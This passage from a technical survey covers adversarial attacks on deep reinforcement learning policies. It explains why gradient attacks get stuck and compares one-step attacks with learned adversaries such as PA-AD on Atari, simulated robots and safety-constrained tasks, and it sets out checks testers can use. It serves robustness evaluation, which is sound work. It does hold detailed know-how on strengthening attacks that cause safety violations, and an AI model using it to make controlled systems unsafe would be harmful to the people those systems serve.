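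The attacker can fix this by climbing 50δ − 10, which is the same command with the tanh removed and the sign reversed. It ranks all perturbations in the same order and has a slope of 50 everywhere. At a true local optimum, a better gradient would not help, and the attacker has to start somewhere else. Poor gradients and true local optima can also occur together. The ripple in the learned constraint discussed earlier, for example, makes the gradient misleading and creates true local optima.

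*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses "gradient-masked" in a different sense. The attacker uses a mask to select which sensor readings to perturb most. The attack also guards against flat starting points by adding a little random noise to the observation before computing the gradient.

### Curvature around the inputs of Atari policies

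Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, measured curvature around the observations of policies that play Atari games. Let J(s) be the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to its preferred action, so that raising J makes the action less likely. They take a small step η along the sign of the gradient and compute

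L = J(s + η) − J(s) − ∇J(s)·η.

If J were linear, L would be zero. On unattacked game frames, L was generally negative, so J rose less than predicted from the gradient. This matters for the one-step attack, which treats the objective as linear. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen also conclude from a separate test with random noise that the linear approximation does not hold in practice.

If the network uses ReLU units, as Atari agents usually do, J can only curve upward within one linear piece, because it is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials minus a linear term. A negative L would therefore mean that the step crossed at least one kink. The guarantees that require a finite β would then not apply to these policies.

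L was clearly larger on attacked frames, and Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen use the difference to detect attacks. They derive this difference from local optimality, modelling the attacker as minimising a loss for a chosen wrong action plus a penalty for distance from the true frame. At a local minimum this total can't curve downward in any direction, so the loss can't curve downward more strongly than the penalty curves upward. They acknowledge that real attacks often have other objectives and may not reach a local minimum.

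The detection rates are hard to reconcile with the idea that L measures convergence. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector caught at least 99.4% of one-step perturbations in each of seven games, although the one-step attack does no iterative search. It caught between 71% and 99% of perturbations from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which does search for a minimum of roughly the assumed form. That attack also looks for small perturbations, so L may partly reflect the size of the perturbation.

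A further experiment shows how much the handling of the gradient can matter. An attacker has to keep L low to evade the detector, but L contains a sign function whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. The researchers replaced that derivative with a usable approximation. They also tried removing the sign function from L, which let them compute its gradient exactly, but that attack performed significantly worse.

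*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) compared gradient directions across the frames of a game. Korkmaz found the single direction that best matches the gradients from one run, then tested it on a second run of the same policy. In Freeway it captured 99% as much of the squared gradient as the second run's own best direction, and in Pong it captured 49% as much. So in Freeway, a perturbation that works on one frame might be a good starting point for the next. The measurement compares different frames, not successive steps of one attack, so it can't show whether an attack gets stuck.

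### More steps and a different objective on a racecar

In *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked policies that drive a simulated racecar in three navigation tasks, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The table gives the average reward per episode, and a lower reward means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Goal | Circle | Button |
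|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 42.1 | 9.1 |
| One-step sign attack | 23.1 | 40.9 | 7.5 |
| PGD, 50 steps | 24.6 | 41.4 | 8.4 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 23.0 | 40.9 | 7.0 |
| Distribution attack, 50 steps | 20.1 | 33.4 | 5.9 |

The one-step attack lowered the reward more than 50-step PGD did in all three tasks, though in Button the difference was within the reported variation. PGD's steps were 2/255 long, so 13 steps in a constant direction would have reached the limit. PGD did better with 100 steps than with 50, which suggests that its steps did not keep a constant direction.

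The objective offers a simpler explanation than local optima, though local optima could also be responsible. These policies sample their actions from a distribution. PGD samples one action for the true observation and another for the perturbed one, and tries to increase the difference between them. Near the true observation the two distributions are almost the same, so the sign of each gradient component depends largely on which actions were drawn. The distribution attack removes this noise by comparing the whole distributions. EOTPGD, a variant of PGD that averages gradients over several random draws, also beat 50-step PGD in every task, but in Circle it only reduced the reward to 40.3. Noise and the choice of objective therefore both seem to contribute to the problem.

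Duan and colleagues report rewards, not the values of F that each attack reached, so their results can't separate the search gap from the objective gap. They also do not report safety costs. (Their printed algorithm adds the clipped error to the perturbed observation instead of the true one, which would let the perturbation outgrow the budget. This is presumably a misprint.)

### Checks for a stuck attack

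A tester can check the search in isolation by recording observations from ordinary episodes, attacking each observation separately, and comparing the values of F. Because the observations are fixed, the attack cannot affect later states.

The first check is to run the attack for more steps. If the attack keeps the best perturbation, extra steps cannot lower its result, and a clear rise means that the shorter run stopped too early. The step sizes should add up to at least 2ε per reading, so that the attack can move each reading from one limit to the other. Repeating the run with smaller steps shows whether the attack was oscillating around a peak. An attack whose result has levelled off may still be at a poor local optimum or in a flat region.

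Restarts address poor local optima. If 100 random starts all fail to beat the value reached from the true observation, then with 95% confidence no more than about 3% of starts lead to a higher value. The test does not bound how much higher that value could be. In the earlier example with ten two-peaked readings, only 0.02% of starts reached the global maximum. Mądry and colleagues found that restarts reached similar values, but they tested image classifiers, and Duan and colleagues do not report the spread of values across restarts for their racecar policies. A tester should therefore measure this spread on the policy being tested instead of assuming that it is small.

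A gradient attack should at least beat random noise of the same size. Suppose F is linear and equally steep in 376 readings, as many as the humanoid has. Moving every reading to its limit in the right direction raises F by 376 units. Moving each to its upper or lower limit at random gains nothing on average, with a standard deviation of about 19 units, so the best of 10,000 random tries gains only about a fifth as much as the gradient attack. If noise matches the attack, the gradient provides almost no guidance. Beating noise is only weak evidence that the gradient is a good guide, because even a poor gradient can do it.

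Gradient-free search is a harder test. It uses less information than a white-box attack, so it should do worse. If it does better, the gradient attack has missed effective perturbations. In Gomes's experiments, the network trained on one-step attacks had 77% accuracy under the one-step attack but 1% under SPSA, a method that estimates slopes from pairs of nearby values. But Adversarial Interpolation had 73.0% accuracy under SPSA and 73.5% under PGD, a difference that would have raised little suspicion, even though AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 39%. Testers can also use perturbations from another model. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations made for one Atari policy also disrupt other policies trained on the same game, so a tester can train a second policy and use its gradients to attack the first.

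Changing the objective can distinguish a failed search from a poorly chosen objective. The tester runs gradient ascent on a different function G, then evaluates the original objective F at the resulting perturbation. If F is higher there than the original attack reached, the search on F failed. If F is lower but the perturbation does more actual harm, F was a poor proxy for the safety cost.

The last check is to repeat the attack with a larger budget. For a fixed observation and a fixed F, every perturbation allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one, so the true maximum can't fall as ε grows. If the attack's result falls, the attack has missed the maximum at the larger budget. The one-step attack on δ − δ², the earlier counterexample to the lemma, fails this check between ε = 0.5 and ε = 1. In Gomes's data, doubling the one-step attack's budget raised the accuracy of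 the network trained on one-step attacks from 77.0% to 88.5%. The same reasoning applies across norms, as in the table of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 results above.

A very large budget allows perturbations whose effect the tester already knows, so the tester can compare the attack with them. Any classifier fails if every image becomes the same grey square, yet PGD with no limit still left Adversarial Interpolation with 4% accuracy. For a policy, the tester can take an observation o recorded at another moment and use δ = o − s, which makes the policy act as it did then. If the budget allows this δ and an attack reaches a lower F than δ gives, the attack has missed at least one better perturbation.

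### Why episode cost can fall with a larger budget

The budget check applies to F at a fixed observation. The total cost of an episode can fall as ε grows even if the attack finds the global maximum of F at every step.

Suppose that a small error in a car's readings can make it brush a wall. The cost critic's estimate of the future cost of brushing is 1, because it is calculated as if the attack then stops and the car steers away. The attack continues, so the car brushes the wall for 40 steps, at a total cost of 40. A larger budget also allows a head-on crash, which costs 2 and ends the episode. The attack now causes the crash, because 2 is more than the critic's estimate of 1 for brushing. The larger budget raises the maximum of F from 1 to 2 but lowers the episode's cost from 40 to 2.

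The worst-case damage over all attacks on the episode still can't fall as the budget grows, because an attacker with the larger budget could make the car brush the wall every time. A drop in measured damage larger than sampling noise therefore proves that the attack at the larger budget is not the strongest one available. The cause could be the search, the objective or, as with this car, the horizon, and the drop alone doesn't show which.

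## Attacks over a whole episode, and comparison with learned adversaries

An attack can find the global optimum of its objective at every step and still do little harm over the episode, because the per-step objective doesn't measure harm over the whole episode. An adversary trained on whole episodes can avoid this problem in principle, but its training is also gradient-based and can stop at a local optimum.

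### A two-step example

Suppose a car reaches a bend beside a wall, and the attacker can choose between two perturbations. Perturbation A makes the car clip the wall, for a penalty of 1, and bounce onto an open stretch where no reading error can do further harm. Perturbation B makes the car enter the bend too wide. This incurs no penalty, and the policy recovers if its readings are then accurate. But a second reading error there makes the car scrape along the wall, for a penalty of 5.

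A cost critic trained on the unattacked policy estimates a cost of 1 for A and 0 for B. Both estimates are correct if the policy is not attacked again. The attack chooses A, which is the global maximum of F, so it has no search gap. Yet the episode's total cost is 1, and the attacker could have raised it to 5. More steps, more restarts or an exact verifier would also return A.

The remedy is a critic whose estimates account for later attack steps. In the wide position, even a one-step attack would choose the perturbation that reduces the reward by 5. If the critic learned from episodes that include this, its estimate of the reward lost by choosing B would rise to 5 (ignoring the discount), and the attack would switch to B. Such episodes are hard to collect because an attacker who always chooses A never puts the car in the wide position.

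*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) uses similar small examples to prove that common one-step objectives can miss the strongest attack. One of these objectives makes the policy's best action less likely. In an invented example, suppose the best action leads to a state where the policy earns 9 if it isn't attacked and 4 if it is, while the other action ends the episode with a reward of 6. The one-step attack pushes the policy towards the action that earns 6. A stronger attacker encourages the best action and attacks afterwards, so the policy earns only 4.

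### The attacker's decision process

With the victim frozen, choosing perturbations is itself a reinforcement learning problem. The attacker sees the true state s and its action is the perturbation δ. The victim's response and the physics together determine the next state, and the attacker's reward is the safety cost. The highest expected cost from each state satisfies

V(s) = max over allowed δ of E[ c(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ], where a = π(s + δ).

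In the car example, V is 5 in the wide position, so V at the bend is the larger of 1 and 0 + 5, which is 5.

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues showed how to solve the reward version of this equation. Their method starts from any guess for V, computes the right-hand side for every state, and uses the result as the next guess. Each round multiplies the largest possible error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, about 460 rounds reduce the error a hundredfold.

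This procedure removes the horizon gap, but every round requires finding the global maximum over δ in every state. If a local search falls short by up to 0.01 each time, the shortfalls can add up to 0.01/(1 − γ), which is 1 for γ = 0.99.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows that the exact calculation is feasible in a small grid world. The policy easily reaches its target when it is not attacked. The attacker may report any of the four neighbouring cells as the policy's position, and the best attacker repeatedly makes the policy walk into a trap. The policy is a table computed without a neural network, so the weakness lies in the policy itself and not in a network's approximation error.

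Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, had already described the attack as a decision process. They let the attacker's reward be any function of the true state and the victim's action, so a safety cost fits directly. They also bound the effect of perturbing every step. If the victim's action probabilities change by at most Lε within the budget (in total variation distance), no attack changes the expected discounted reward by more than

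2Lε(R + γ‖V‖)/(1 − γ),

where R limits the reward of one step and ‖V‖ is the largest absolute value of any state without an attack. With Lε = 0.05, R = 1, γ = 0.99 and ‖V‖ = 100, the bound is 1,000. The discounted reward always lies between −100 and 100, so no attack could change it by more than 200, and the bound is uninformative.

The reduction to a decision process assumes that the victim reacts only to its current observation. If the victim has memory, the attacker's state must include that memory.

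### How a learned adversary is trained

For larger tasks, Zhang and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network that receives the true state and outputs a perturbation, which they clip to the budget. They run the victim under these perturbations, record the rewards it loses, and adjust the adversary's weights with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The attack doesn't need the victim's gradients because it treats the victim as part of the environment. They write "optimal" in quotation marks because the trained network is not guaranteed to reach the theoretical optimum.

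PPO still uses gradient ascent, but on the adversary's weights φ instead of the perturbation. It maximizes J(φ), the expected cost of an episode. A local optimum is now a set of weights that no small change improves, even though a very different adversary might do far more harm.

The version that Russo and Proutiere trained makes the link to one-step attacks explicit. Let χ be the adversary's network, which maps the true state s to a false observation o = χ(s). Written for a cost, the gradient is

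∇J(φ) = E[ ∇ₐQ(s, a) · ∇ₒπ(o) · ∇_φχ(s) ], where a = π(o).

A one-step attack with a cost critic computes the first two factors, which are how the estimated cost changes with the action and how the action changes with the observation. The third factor converts these into a gradient for the adversary's weights, so what the adversary learns in one state affects its perturbations in others. The critic Q also differs because it estimates the future cost assuming the attack continues, an estimate that the attacker at the bend lacked.

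Russo and Proutiere suggest combining the two methods when the attacker knows the victim's policy. The adversary explores by adding random noise to its perturbations, and at randomly chosen steps they also mix in the direction that a one-step gradient attack would take. They limit this to some steps because it biases exploration towards short-term damage.

Exploration noise can also move an adversary past a local optimum. On the two-peak function from earlier, plain gradient ascent from the true reading stops at the lower peak. Suppose the adversary instead draws its perturbation from a normal distribution, clips it to the budget, and uses the gradient to move the mean. The mean moves right, towards the lower peak, when the standard deviation is 0.1, but at 0.6 enough samples land on the higher peak that it moves left. If F is a sum of ten such terms, the same noise moves all ten means towards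 the higher peaks, while random restarts needed thousands of attempts. In a real network, though, the readings interact, and noise in one can hide the effect of another.

### The director and the actor

A learned adversary has to output one number per sensor reading, so 111 for a simulated ant and thousands for the pixels of an Atari game. But the perturbation matters only by changing the victim's action, and the ant's action is just eight numbers, one per motor. Sun and colleagues use this difference in size in their attack, PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director).

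PA-AD has two parts, a director and an actor. The director is a policy trained by reinforcement learning to choose how the victim's behaviour should change. The actor is a gradient search for a perturbation that produces that change. If the victim's actions are discrete, the director selects one, and the actor maximises the victim's score for that action minus its highest score for any other action. If actions are continuous, the director sets a target action, and the actor brings the victim's action as close to it as possible. In the car example, the director would learn to target a wide entry at the bend, and the actor would find the GPS error that causes it.

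For a victim that randomises over a list of actions, the director chooses a direction in which to shift the probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far that way as the budget allows. If the attacker changes the probabilities in only one state, along a straight line, the expected reward keeps rising, keeps falling or stays constant. At least one of the strongest attacks therefore lies at the far end of a line, which justifies shifting as far as possible. Sun and colleagues prove that the best director, combined with an actor that solves its problem exactly, gives the strongest attack on the whole episode.

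In their experiments, the actor takes a single sign step. They acknowledge that the formulation is optimal but that training is not guaranteed to reach the optimum in practice. The search gap therefore reappears in the actor. The director can partly compensate, because it learns from the actor's results and stops proposing actions that the sign step fails to produce. But a better director will not help if the sign step never reaches the only perturbation that triggers a crash.

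### When a stationary adversary is the best one

In one idealised case, an adversary using gradient ascent can't get stuck at a poor local optimum. Suppose there are finitely many states and allowed perturbations, and the adversary stores a separate probability ν(δ|s) for each perturbation in each state. Let d(s) be the discounted share of time spent in state s, and let Q(s, δ) be the expected cost of choosing δ there and following ν afterwards. The derivative of J with respect to ν(δ|s) is then d(s)Q(s, δ)/(1 − γ).

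At a stationary point, the adversary gives no probability to a perturbation with less than the highest Q in any state it visits, because moving that probability to a better perturbation would raise J to first order. If it visits every state, this holds everywhere, so its values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation and the stationary point is a global optimum.

The same reasoning limits how far an unfinished adversary is from the best one:

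J* − J(ν) ≤ D × max over ν′ of ⟨ν′ − ν, ∇J(ν)⟩.

Here J* is the cost under the best adversary, and D is the maximum, over all states, of the time spent in a state under the best adversary divided by the time spent there under ν. The maximum on the right is the stationarity measure c from earlier, applied to probabilities instead of a perturbation. This kind of inequality is called gradient domination. For this adversary, c = 0 and a finite D together prove that no better attack exists, whereas for a single perturbation c could be zero at the lower of two peaks.

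The car shows what happens when D is infinite. Let p be the probability that the adversary chooses B at the bend, and q the probability that it chooses the harmful perturbation in the wide position. The expected cost is

J = (1 − p) + 5pq,

with slope 5q − 1 in p and 5p in q. At p = q = 0, the slope in p is −1 and the slope in q is zero. The adversary is at a local optimum with J = 1, because it never visits the wide position and so never learns what it could do there. With small steps, it reaches the attack that costs 5 only if p + q starts above 0.2. If some episodes began in the wide position, q would always rise, and the only stationary point would be p = q = 1.

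A longer sequence makes the attacker more likely to get stuck. If the attacker needed ten correct choices in a row, each with probability one half at the start, it would see the damage in only one episode in 1,024. Trying the sequence would then gain about 0.005 on average, while A always gains 1.

The result also depends on the adversary storing probabilities. On the two-peak function, this lets it move probability from one end of the budget to the other without passing through the dip, whereas an adversary that stores one perturbation per state and moves it along the gradient has to cross it.

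Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, derive the gradient for an adversary that stores one perturbation per state. For a victim that randomises its actions, and with the sign set for a cost, the slope in the perturbation δ used in state s is

d(s)/(1 − γ) × E[ Q(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s + δ) ],

where the victim draws a from π(·|s + δ), and Q assumes that the attack continues. The expectation is the gradient of a one-step objective, the average of Q over the victim's actions. A sign step ignores the factor in front as long as the adversary visits the state. Each step therefore moves the perturbation as a one-step attack would if its critic expected further attacks. This addresses the horizon gap but leaves the local optima of the one-step objective in place. In a state that the adversary never visits, d(s) is zero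 and the perturbation doesn't change at all.

Another reason the guarantee fails for a neural adversary is that it uses the same weights in every state. Changing the weights to make the perturbation in one state more harmful can make the perturbation in another less harmful, so training can stop at a compromise that no small change to the weights improves.

### Strong adversaries as training partners

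Researchers also train policies against learned adversaries, and a policy can then get stuck in a local optimum. Li and colleagues study a setting in which no allowed perturbation changes which action is best. In this setting, the policy with the highest reward without an attack is also the best one against the strongest attack, so in theory a policy can be robust without giving up reward when there is no attack.

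In practice, training against the strongest adversary that could be computed lowered the reward when there was no attack by 32% to 72% on four simulated robots. But it improved the worst result under six test attacks, for example from −3,107 to 1,648 on a simulated ant.

Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the shape of the training objective. The adversary lowers the objective sharply for fragile policies but barely for robust ones, so the robust policies are separated by deep valleys that gradient ascent can't cross. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting policies converged to the same poor stationary policy.

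The robots are too complex for such a direct demonstration, but a second experiment supports the account. Li and colleagues replaced the adversary used in training with one whose only objective is to change the policy's action as much as possible. The resulting policies earned 75% to 156% more reward than the original ones without an attack, and 4% to 209% more under the worst test attack. If training against the strongest adversary had found its global optimum, no other policy could have had a better worst case. So unless the six test attacks are a very poor guide to the worst case, the original training did not reach the global optimum. Either a local optimum or slow learning could have caused this.

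Training against a weaker adversary doesn't always make a policy more robust. Zhang and colleagues tested policies trained against a critic-based attack. On a one-legged hopper, the strongest test attack reduced their reward to 291, compared with 636 for an ordinary policy. On a two-legged walker, the rewards were 733 and 1,086, respectively.

Li and colleagues also prove that training against an adversary converges to a stationary policy. Their upper bound on the average squared gradient has one term that shrinks as training continues and another that is proportional to the adversary's error. If the adversary is stuck at a poor perturbation, training the policy further does not remove the second term.

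### Learned adversaries against one-step attacks

The table combines results from Zhang et al. and Sun et al. on the same four policies, with an ℓ∞ budget on rescaled readings. Each entry is the average reward over 50 episodes, and a lower reward means a stronger attack. The critic attack and the robust-critic attack both follow a critic's gradient, but the robust critic is trained on the frozen victim's episodes, with a penalty for large changes in its estimates when the action changes slightly. The action-difference attack maximises the change in the victim's action.

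| | Hopper | Walker | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | 11 | 17 | 17 | 111 |
| Budget ε | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| No attack | 3,167 | 4,472 | 7,117 | 5,687 |
| Random noise | 2,101 | 3,007 | 5,486 | 5,261 |
| Critic | 1,464 | 3,424 | 5,761 | 4,934 |
| Action difference | 1,410 | 2,869 | 1,836 | 1,759 |
| Robust critic | 794 | 1,336 | 489 | 268 |
| Learned adversary | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
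| PA-AD | 160 | 804 | −356 | −2,580 |

On every task, at least one adversary trained on whole episodes beat all the one-step attacks. Zhang and colleagues report that the robust-critic attack made the half-cheetah and ant robots stop, while the learned adversary made them run backwards.

The horizon explains at most part of this difference. On the walker and the half-cheetah, the critic attack did no better than random noise. Changing the critic, while still attacking one step at a time, recovered most of the lost strength. The robust-critic attack caused 66% to 85% as much reward loss as the strongest attack in each column. The rest could come from planning ahead, remaining errors in the critic or a better search. Zhang and colleagues also report the best result over several settings for the robust-critic attack and the learned adversary, which gave these two more attempts than some of the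 other attacks.

On Atari games, however, Sun and colleagues found that the one-step attack that makes the policy's best action less likely was stronger than Zhang's learned adversary on all 13 policies they tested. In Pong, with a budget of 0.0002 on pixel values between 0 and 1, the one-step attack reduced one policy's score from 21 to −10, while the learned adversary left it at 20. The learned adversary has the better objective, but it had to learn by trial and error how to change every pixel.

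PA-AD reduced the same score to −21, the lowest possible, after as many training steps as the learned adversary. Its actor searches for the perturbation with one sign step, as the original version of the one-step attack does. Because the two searches over pixels are so similar, the difference between −10 and −21 is good evidence that choosing the right target action matters. The comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from planning ahead and how much comes from a better objective for the current step.

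An adversary with an optimal formulation can still learn an attack that is far from optimal, even in robot control. Sun and colleagues attacked an ant policy that had been trained for robustness and earned a reward of 4,292 without an attack. Zhang's learned adversary reduced the reward to 2,511, and PA-AD reduced it to −1,296 with the same budget. A tester relying on Zhang's adversary would have overestimated the policy's worst-case reward by at least 3,800.

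### Comparisons from 2025, and earlier look-ahead attacks

More recently, Li and colleagues tested six attacks on 20 policies, five for each of the four robots. PA-AD was the strongest on ten policies, the learned adversary on seven and the robust-critic attack on three.

The last three cases are the most informative. On the hopper policy that Li and colleagues trained with their own method, the robust-critic attack reduced the average reward to 1,340, compared with 1,728 under the learned adversary and 1,908 under PA-AD. The standard deviations over 50 episodes were 42, 62 and 410, so chance variation between episodes doesn't explain the gap. The robust-critic attack computes its perturbation from the current state, so a large enough adversary network could imitate it. The best learned adversary would therefore be at least as strong, so training failed to find it. Poor exploration, too little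 training and a local optimum in the weights are all possible causes.

A tester should run both kinds of attack and keep the lower result. Training an adversary several times from different initial weights also helps, for the same reason that one-step attacks use random restarts.

Russo and Proutiere report that their trained attacks outperformed gradient attacks on small control tasks and Pong. For Pong, they suggest describing the game by the positions of the ball and the two bats, so that the adversary has far fewer numbers to choose than with a full image. This requires an expert who knows which features matter, and the adversary is limited to perturbations that those features can describe.

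In 2019, Lee and colleagues compared planned attacks with step-by-step ones, perturbing a policy's actions instead of its observations. Their look-ahead attack predicts the next few steps and divides a shared budget among them, while their myopic attack has a separate budget for each step. With the same total budget, the look-ahead attack lowered the reward considerably more. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of planning, because the look-ahead attack could also save its budget for moments when the policy was vulnerable and then use a larger perturbation than the myopic attack was allowed.

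### Lost reward and safety cost

Most of these comparisons measure lost reward, which can rank attacks differently from safety cost. Under a speed limit, for example, the robust-critic attack that stopped the half-cheetah would have caused no violations, while an attack in the table that reduced reward much less might have caused many by making the robot run too fast. An adversary trained to reduce reward isn't rewarded for causing such violations. The tester can train it to increase safety cost instead by changing one line of the training loop. But if violations are rare at first, the adversary has little to learn from, as with the car that never reaches the wide position.

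Even with the right cost, an episode total can't show which gap a better attack has closed. A tester can separate them on a small policy by holding one part fixed at a time:

1. Take the ordinary cost critic and compare PGD with an exact search on the same observations. Any difference in F is the search gap.
2. Keep the exact search and replace the critic with one trained while the attack continues, making sure that its training episodes also cover states the old attack avoided. If both critics are accurate, the rise in the episode's cost comes from the horizon.
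3. Check each critic against simulated episodes that start with the same action. For the first critic the attack stops after that action, and for the second it continues. Any mismatch is an error in the objective.

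## Safety attacks compared in simulation and on a robot

Liu et al., Jiang et al. and Fan et al. all judge an attack by the safety violations it causes. None of their experiments measures the search gap with random restarts or an exact search, so the evidence on local optima is indirect. It comes from comparing different attacks on the same policy, or the same attack before and after one of its parts is changed.

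### Raising the cost and raising the reward

Liu and colleagues tested two attacks that follow a critic's gradient. The maximum-cost attack increases the future cost estimated by one critic, and the maximum-reward attack increases the future reward estimated by another. Raising the reward can also make a policy unsafe, because in a safety task the constraint often stops the policy from earning more. For example, a robot rewarded for speed can earn more by breaking its speed limit.

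Liu and colleagues prove that if the victim earns the most reward of all policies that satisfy the constraint, any attack that raises its reward must make it violate the constraint. The attack makes the victim behave like some other policy, and if that policy earned more while satisfying the constraint, the victim would not have been the best. The proof doesn't bound the size of the violation. A trained policy is also rarely exactly optimal, so an attack may raise its reward a little without any violation.

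Lowering the reward did not cause violations. Under an attack that minimised the reward critic, the average cost per episode on four tasks was 0.0, 0.0, 0.03 and 1.17, no higher than without an attack.

Liu and colleagues prove that a best attacker exists, meaning one that takes all its later perturbations into account. The attacks they ran have a horizon gap because they use critics of the unattacked policy, which assume no later perturbations. This gap undermines one of their guarantees, that a policy within its cost limit under the maximum-cost attack is safe under every allowed perturbation. The guarantee is true by definition for the best attacker, but the proof uses the practical attack's formula as if it described that attacker. A policy that has withstood only the practical attack therefore has no such guarantee.

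They also bound the cost of attacking a whole episode. Let L, C and γ be as in their one-step bound, and let p be the highest probability of entering an unsafe state next, from any state. The expected discounted cost is then at most

κ + 2LεC(1/(1 − γ) + 4γLε/(1 − γ)²)(p + γ/(1 − γ)).

With L = 1, ε = 0.05, C = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound exceeds the limit κ by more than 20,000, although a violation at every step forever would total only 100. The excess drops below 100 only if Lε is less than about 0.0025, meaning that no allowed perturbation shifts more than about 0.25% of the policy's action probability. The bound equals κ when ε or L is zero, which is why Liu and colleagues call it tight, but this does not make it close to the true worst case at other values.

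### Results on six simulated tasks

Liu and colleagues trained cars, drones and four-legged "ants" on two kinds of task. In the Run tasks, a robot must stay in a corridor and under a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for following a circle that extends beyond the safe region. The table gives the average cost per episode for policies with a cost limit of 5, over five training runs and 50 episodes each. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.05 for the cars and 0.025 for the others. Both critic attacks took up to 200 gradient steps, starting from the true observation.

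| | Car-Run | Drone-Run | Ant-Run | Car-Circle | Drone-Circle | Ant-Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Random noise | 16.7 | 20.5 | 2.2 | 29.6 | 14.3 | 4.9 |
| Action difference | 0.0 | 48.3 | 7.1 | 4.9 | 42.0 | 4.9 |
| Maximum cost | 184.0 | 79.0 | 65.6 | 38.6 | 24.1 | 67.4 |
| Maximum reward | 184.1 | 78.8 | 120.7 | 89.2 | 20.0 | 80.6 |

On both car tasks, the action-difference attack caused fewer violations than random noise. Liu and colleagues suggest that the attack may keep the car away from dangerous places by reducing the reward, which is an objective gap. They also tried a version that attacks only in the roughly 10% of states with the highest estimated future cost. On Car-Circle, this raised the cost from 4.9 to 21.9.

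On Ant-Run and Car-Circle, the maximum-reward attack caused over 50 more violations per episode than the maximum-cost attack, so the maximum-cost attack fell at least that far short of the worst case. Any of the three gaps could be responsible. Violations are rare once a policy is safe, so the cost critic may have had few examples to learn from, whereas the reward critic gets a signal at every step. Liu and colleagues believe results depend heavily on the quality of the two critics. In another set of Car-Circle runs, they weighted the cost critic three quarters and the reward critic one quarter, and the average cost was 84.7. A nearly flat cost critic would explain this, because even a small share of the reward gradient would then determine the attack's direction.

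On Drone-Circle, the maximum-reward attack reduced the reward from 707 to 122. Stopping at a poor local optimum or ignoring later steps could make the attack useless, but neither can explain this drop. If the critic is exact and the attack never returns a perturbation with a lower F than the true observation, attacking only the first step can't lower the expected reward, because the critic correctly estimates the effect of a single attacked step. For the same reason, attacking the second step as well can't lower it, and so on through the episode. This is the policy improvement theorem of reinforcement learning.

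The fall must therefore come from errors in the critic, or from gradient steps that overshoot and lower F. The argument applies to discounted reward, and the 83% fall was measured in total reward, but discounting is unlikely to explain a fall that large.

### An attack guided by a safety margin

Jiang and colleagues use the temporal-logic safety margin to choose a target action, rather than following a critic's gradient, and then search for a false observation that makes the policy take that action.

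Their argument against reward-based attacks also concerns the objective. At each step, the reward for their policies is the smaller of a goal score and the safety margin. The goal score is negative until the vehicle reaches the goal, and the margin is positive while the vehicle is safe, so the reward equals the goal score as long as the vehicle is safe and has not arrived. An attack that lowers this reward delays the vehicle but does not necessarily reduce the safety margin.

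The table gives the percentage of 500 runs at ε = 0.15 that ended in a violation. Without an attack, the rate was below 2% on every task. An attacker who doesn't know the policy uses a surrogate's gradients. An attacker who doesn't know the dynamics gets the target action from a learned adversary.

| Attacker knows | PointGoal | CarCircle | DC motor | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and dynamics | 74.6 | 90.4 | 46.0 | 46.2 |
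| Policy only | 62.4 | 32.6 | 41.2 | 38.6 |
| Dynamics only | 52.0 | 26.8 | 24.4 | 35.6 |
| Neither | 38.6 | 19.2 | 22.4 | 28.8 |
| Neither, best of three earlier attacks | 11.4 | 16.8 | 21.2 | 23.0 |

Jiang and colleagues compare the 90.4% on CarCircle with rates below 17% for the earlier attacks. But they ran those attacks without access to the policy or the dynamics, so the fair comparison is with 19.2%. On that basis, their attack is clearly better on PointGoal and probably better on Bicycle. On the other two tasks, the difference is no larger than chance would produce in 500 runs.

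The first four rows are more informative about the gaps because they all use the same sign-step search. On CarCircle, keeping the target action but replacing the victim's gradients with a surrogate's reduced the violation rate from 90.4% to 26.8%. Keeping the victim's gradients but taking the target action from a learned adversary reduced it to 32.6%. Both changes alter the objective the attack optimizes, so an objective gap probably explains most of the lost strength. A different objective can also have different local optima, and the experiment can't rule out that these contributed.

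Jiang and colleagues add a stealth condition to the budget, which requires the false observation to make the goal score look better than it is. The allowed perturbations may then no longer form a ball, a box, or even a convex set, so the convergence results for those shapes do not apply directly.

In a January 2026 journal version, Jiang and colleagues argue that policies trained by other safe reinforcement learning methods are vulnerable to the same attack.

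### A cost that does not change with the budget

In the February version of their paper, Fan and colleagues gave a maximum-cost attack the true constraint of Safe-Ant-Velocity, a task with a speed limit. The average cost was 23.6 without an attack. Under attack, it was 25.4, 22.9, 24.4 and 23.3 at four increasing budgets that spanned a tenfold range. These four values average 24.0 and show no upward trend, so the attack seems to have had no effect, though noise could hide an effect of one or two units.

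A search that never leaves its starting point would produce this pattern. If the gradient at the true observation is zero, or too small to move the perturbation, a larger budget makes no difference. This can happen even when the attacker knows the true constraint, because a cost that is always either 0 or 1 has no useful gradient.

The search might also have increased the objective F without changing the ant's speed. That would leave the cost flat too, although a tenfold larger error would normally change the robot's behaviour somehow. A third possibility is that the policy is robust at these budgets.

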